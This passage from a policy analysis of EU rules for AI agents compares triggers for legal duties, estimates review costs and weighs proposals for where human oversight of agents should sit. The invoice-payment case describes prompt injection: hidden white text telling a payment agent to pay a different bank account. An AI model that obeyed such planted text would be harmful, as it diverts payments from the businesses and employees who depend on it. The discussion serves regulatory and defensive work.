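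If the agent's model is above the compute threshold, its developer has to test for cyberattacks and loss of control, which are both relevant here. But the developer does not know that this retailer has given the agent access to its live systems. The retailer could also switch to a model below the threshold and leave the agent's access unchanged.

Only the deployment-based trigger responds to the retailer's decision. It would raise constant false alarms unless it could distinguish live systems from test copies, where most of a coding agent's mistakes harm nobody.

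Other EU laws cover some of the remaining risk. Data protection law applies to the customers' details, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected devices and software, can apply to an agent sold as installable software. But Nannini and colleagues point out that the Cyber Resilience Act is about protecting systems from attack, not harm an agent does in normal operation. They also think the EU's general product safety law probably does not cover stand-alone software. They conclude that no EU law requires an agent outside the high-risk category to be safe in normal operation before release. If the agent misread an instruction and deleted 5,000 orders, customers might be able to claim damages afterwards, but nobody would have had to assess that risk in advance.

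### A small model that makes payments

A wholesaler uses a model with 8 billion parameters to read suppliers' invoices and pay them. Paying invoices is not a listed use, although assessing whether a person can repay a loan would be. The model is far below the systemic-risk threshold. Only the deployment-based trigger fires, on the day the wholesaler gives the agent permission to pay.

The danger comes from combining this permission with documents from outside the company. An invoice could contain a line of white text that tells the agent to use a different bank account, a trick called *prompt injection*. The Spanish data protection authority has adopted a test for such combinations, the "rule of 2", in guidance that Nannini and colleagues describe. Without human oversight, an agent should not do all three of the following:

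- process input from untrusted sources
- access sensitive data
- take autonomous action that affects people

The payment agent does the first two every day, and the third whenever it pays a supplier who is a sole trader. A stronger model might be better at spotting the hidden instruction, so a small model could be more dangerous in this job than a frontier model, contrary to the assumption behind compute thresholds.

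A limit on each payment would only partly help, because it doesn't cap total spending. If the wholesaler caps payments at €5,000, an agent can still spend €1 million overnight by making 200 of them. Hacker and Holweg propose a legal list of transactions that agents may not conclude, or may conclude only with extra safeguards, and give €1 million as an example of a value threshold. The 200 payments would escape a threshold that applied to each transaction separately, so the rule would need to count the total over a day or a week.

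In one respect, the case for a legal duty is weaker here than in hiring. The wholesaler loses its own money when the agent pays a fraudster, so it already has a good reason to set limits. That incentive is less reliable if the agent also runs payroll, because employees go without wages when it pays the wrong account.

### A frontier model in a chat window

A developer offers its most advanced model only through a chat window, with no memory, web access or connections. Someone could still ask it how to make a virus more dangerous, and the answer could do great harm even though the model is only allowed to write.

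The capability-based trigger fires before release, which is the right time because the developer cannot take back an answer once someone has read it. A permission-based trigger never fires. A trigger based on the number of users would fire only after millions of people had access, and it would also fire for a weak model with as many users.

Whether the function-based trigger applies depends on how the dispute described above is resolved, since users can paste CVs into any chat window. Some of the Act's bans may also apply to systems without a specific purpose. Hacker and Holweg read the bans on subliminal manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people as requiring only general capability, even if neither the provider nor the customer intended the result. Their reading is broad, and a court might want evidence of what a system did in practice.

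### What reviews cost

How much a deployment-based trigger costs depends mostly on how often it fires. Take an invented firm that wants to know whether each of its AI tools is still in the right category. All the inputs are assumptions:

- The firm has 40 tools, each with three recorded changes a month, such as a new feature, permission or model.
- Twelve times a year, a tool moves into a stricter category. Nine of these moves come with a recorded change, and three come only from a new use.
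- Each review takes half a working day, covers the whole tool, and ends five days after it falls due.
- A list of set events, such as a new permission to act, covers a tenth of the recorded changes, including the nine that matter.
- Reviews are evenly spread over the year and always reach the right answer.

| When the firm reviews a tool | Reviews a year | Working days a year | Days in the wrong category, all tools together |
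|---|---|---|---|
| After every recorded change | 1,440 | 720 | About 75 |
| After set events only | 144 | 72 | About 212 |
| Once a year | 40 | 20 | 2,250 |

With yearly reviews, each of the 12 moves waits half a year on average, plus five days for the review, for a total of 12 × 187.5 = 2,250 days. With set events, the nine recorded moves take five days each. The other three wait an average of about 51 days for the tool's next review, plus five days for the review itself, so the total is 45 + 167 = 212 days. With a review after every change, those three wait about five days for the next review, and the total falls to 45 + 30 = 75 days.

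Replacing yearly reviews with reviews triggered by set events takes 52 more working days and avoids about 2,040 days in the wrong category. Reviewing every change as well would take another 648 working days, the work of about three full-time employees, and avoid only 137 more days in the wrong category.

These results depend on a good list of events. If the list missed four of the nine recorded moves, the total would rise to about 415 days, which is still less than a fifth of the yearly figure. A tool with no set events is a bigger problem, because recruiters could start pasting CVs into it and nobody would review it for years. The firm could limit this by adding a yearly review of every tool, which would take 20 more working days.

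A day in the wrong category also matters much more for some tools than for others. If one of the tools screens 20,000 applicants a year, about 10,300 people would apply during the average wait under yearly reviews, compared with about 270 during a five-day review. The firm should review a tool like that before removing the approval step.

The calculation covers only checking whether a tool is in the right category. If it isn't, the firm also has to meet the stricter duties, which would take far more than half a day.

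### Proposals that combine triggers

The cases suggest using each kind of trigger for a different purpose. A capability-based trigger would put duties on the developer of a powerful model, however its customers use it. A function-based trigger would determine what a company owes the people its system affects, such as an explanation or a human review. Deployment facts would only prompt a reassessment.

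The EU AI Act already has the first two parts. Adding the third would help with the office assistant. When the administrator connects the hiring records at Stage 2, the software would prompt them to enter whose records they are and what the assistant will do with them. The company would have to check whether the high-risk duties apply if the assistant will compare applicants, but would just record the answer and continue if it will find phone numbers.

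This would also weaken the incentive to avoid the trigger. Under a rule that made every new connection high-risk, a firm could save the whole cost of compliance by avoiding one. If a connection leads only to a half-day review, avoiding it saves little, at least for firms that expect the review to keep their tool out of the stricter category. A firm that suspects its tool belongs in that category would still want to avoid the review.

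Nannini and colleagues would go further and let deployment facts determine how much oversight each action needs. A person would review a credit decision near the cut-off, while a clear case would go through without review, even though both are the same kind of decision. While waiting for the person's decision, the agent would continue any work that did not depend on it. This would use people's attention better than asking them to approve everything. But it relies on the system to identify its own difficult cases, and a biased model can be confident in a wrong decision.

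Hacker and Holweg consider a new legal category of "GPAI agents" (general-purpose AI agents). It would cover agents that many companies build into their own products, as they now do with general-purpose models. Whoever assembled the agent would assess its tool use and the limits on its autonomy once, so that its customers would not each have to. The Act's current triggers miss a widely sold coding agent built on a small model, but the new category could cover it.

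Hacker and Holweg see no major urgency for a new category. They argue that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, whose developer already has duties, and that another layer of duties would burden the many small firms that build agents. They add that liability and cybersecurity law cover part of the remaining risk. Their argument about the model is convincing for agents built on frontier models but weak for agents built on small models, because the developers of small models have no systemic-risk duties. They accept that the case for a new category may become stronger as agents gain memory and combine several models.

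### The case against combining them

Companies already have several sets of duties for the same system. An EU bank that uses AI to score borrowers must follow data protection, consumer credit and equality law as well as the AI Act, and Reed and colleagues say these laws apply incompatible tests to it. If the bank finds bias while monitoring the system for one regulator, that finding can become evidence of a breach for another, while a company that monitors very little can plausibly say it did not know about the bias.

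A deployment-based trigger could make this worse, because it relies on records that a company might prefer not to have. Regulators can offer some reassurance. The UK's data protection authority, for example, says it considers whether an organisation reported a problem itself. But that promise does not bind other regulators or a rejected applicant who sues.

Combining triggers also spreads responsibility across more parties. The model's developer would answer for its capabilities, the vendor for the stated purpose, and the employer for permissions and use. If the assistant wrongly rejects people after a model update, each can say it did its own part correctly. The person assigned to watch the system may then take the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis that calls such a person a "liability sponge".

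Better information would help. The original system's provider now has a duty to help a new provider, and Hacker and Holweg want to extend it to the developer of the underlying model, since only the developer knows how it trained the model. British financial rules require firms to make sure that outsourcing suppliers disclose developments that could materially affect the service. Reed and colleagues report that suppliers responded by offering contract terms written for financial firms. A similar rule for hiring tools could oblige an employer to obtain notice of a new model, which would deal with part of the problem at Stage 5.

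Adding thresholds also gives companies more of them to stay under. Banks' conduits showed how much business can build up on the side of a single threshold where the rules cost less, and three yes-or-no triggers produce eight combinations, each with its own duties. How much this matters depends on whether a company has to avoid all three triggers, because any one of them imposes duties, or just one, because duties apply only when all three are met.

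The rule of 2 is of the second type, but it is meant to be easy to escape. The wholesaler can stay within the rule by having a person approve each payment or by letting the agent read only invoices from verified senders, and either step makes the fraud harder. The same structure would work badly for a rule that applied only to frontier models in listed uses with no human approval, because an employer could escape it by switching to a smaller model without making applicants any better off.

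### Where oversight should sit

A combined scheme still needs someone to watch the system after the trigger has fired. Hacker and Holweg want oversight to concentrate on the *orchestration layer*, the software that divides a job among several agents and collects their results. They argue that an agent's risk depends on where it works, so someone has to test it in that setting. They also argue that good results for each component do not show that the whole system is safe. For autonomous agents in high-risk settings, they would require a written protocol for how often people review the agent's work, what they look at and how they record the results.

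Reed and colleagues doubt that periodic review is enough. They want reviewers to have live access to an agent's logs and, possibly, the power to suspend it. They expect AI systems to do most of the monitoring, because people could not keep up. They also want regulators to look for patterns across many firms at once.

Under Hacker and Holweg's proposal, the employer might check a sample of the assistant's rejections every week. This would suit Stage 4, where the fault is in one company's set-up, although 385 more people would apply before the next check. At Stage 5, a new model might rank people with career breaks slightly lower at 3,000 employers. Each employer would see a small shift that could easily be due to chance. A regulator with figures from all the employers could see the pattern within days, which is the strongest argument for Reed and colleagues' approach.

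That approach is also much harder to carry out. Detailed logs pose privacy risks, and Hacker and Holweg warn that recording every step an agent takes would use an enormous amount of storage and energy. Regulators would also need specialists. METR, which tests frontier models almost entirely for risks from agents, employs about 30 people for that work, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. It pays technical staff $200,000 to $340,000 a year, while senior technical posts at the EU's AI Office pay $52,000 to $109,000.

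Regulators could start with only monthly totals from large vendors, showing how many applicants their tools ranked and what share of each group the tools shortlisted. These totals would reveal a shift like the one at Stage 5 without anyone reading CVs. Vendors would first have to know which customers were using a general assistant for hiring.
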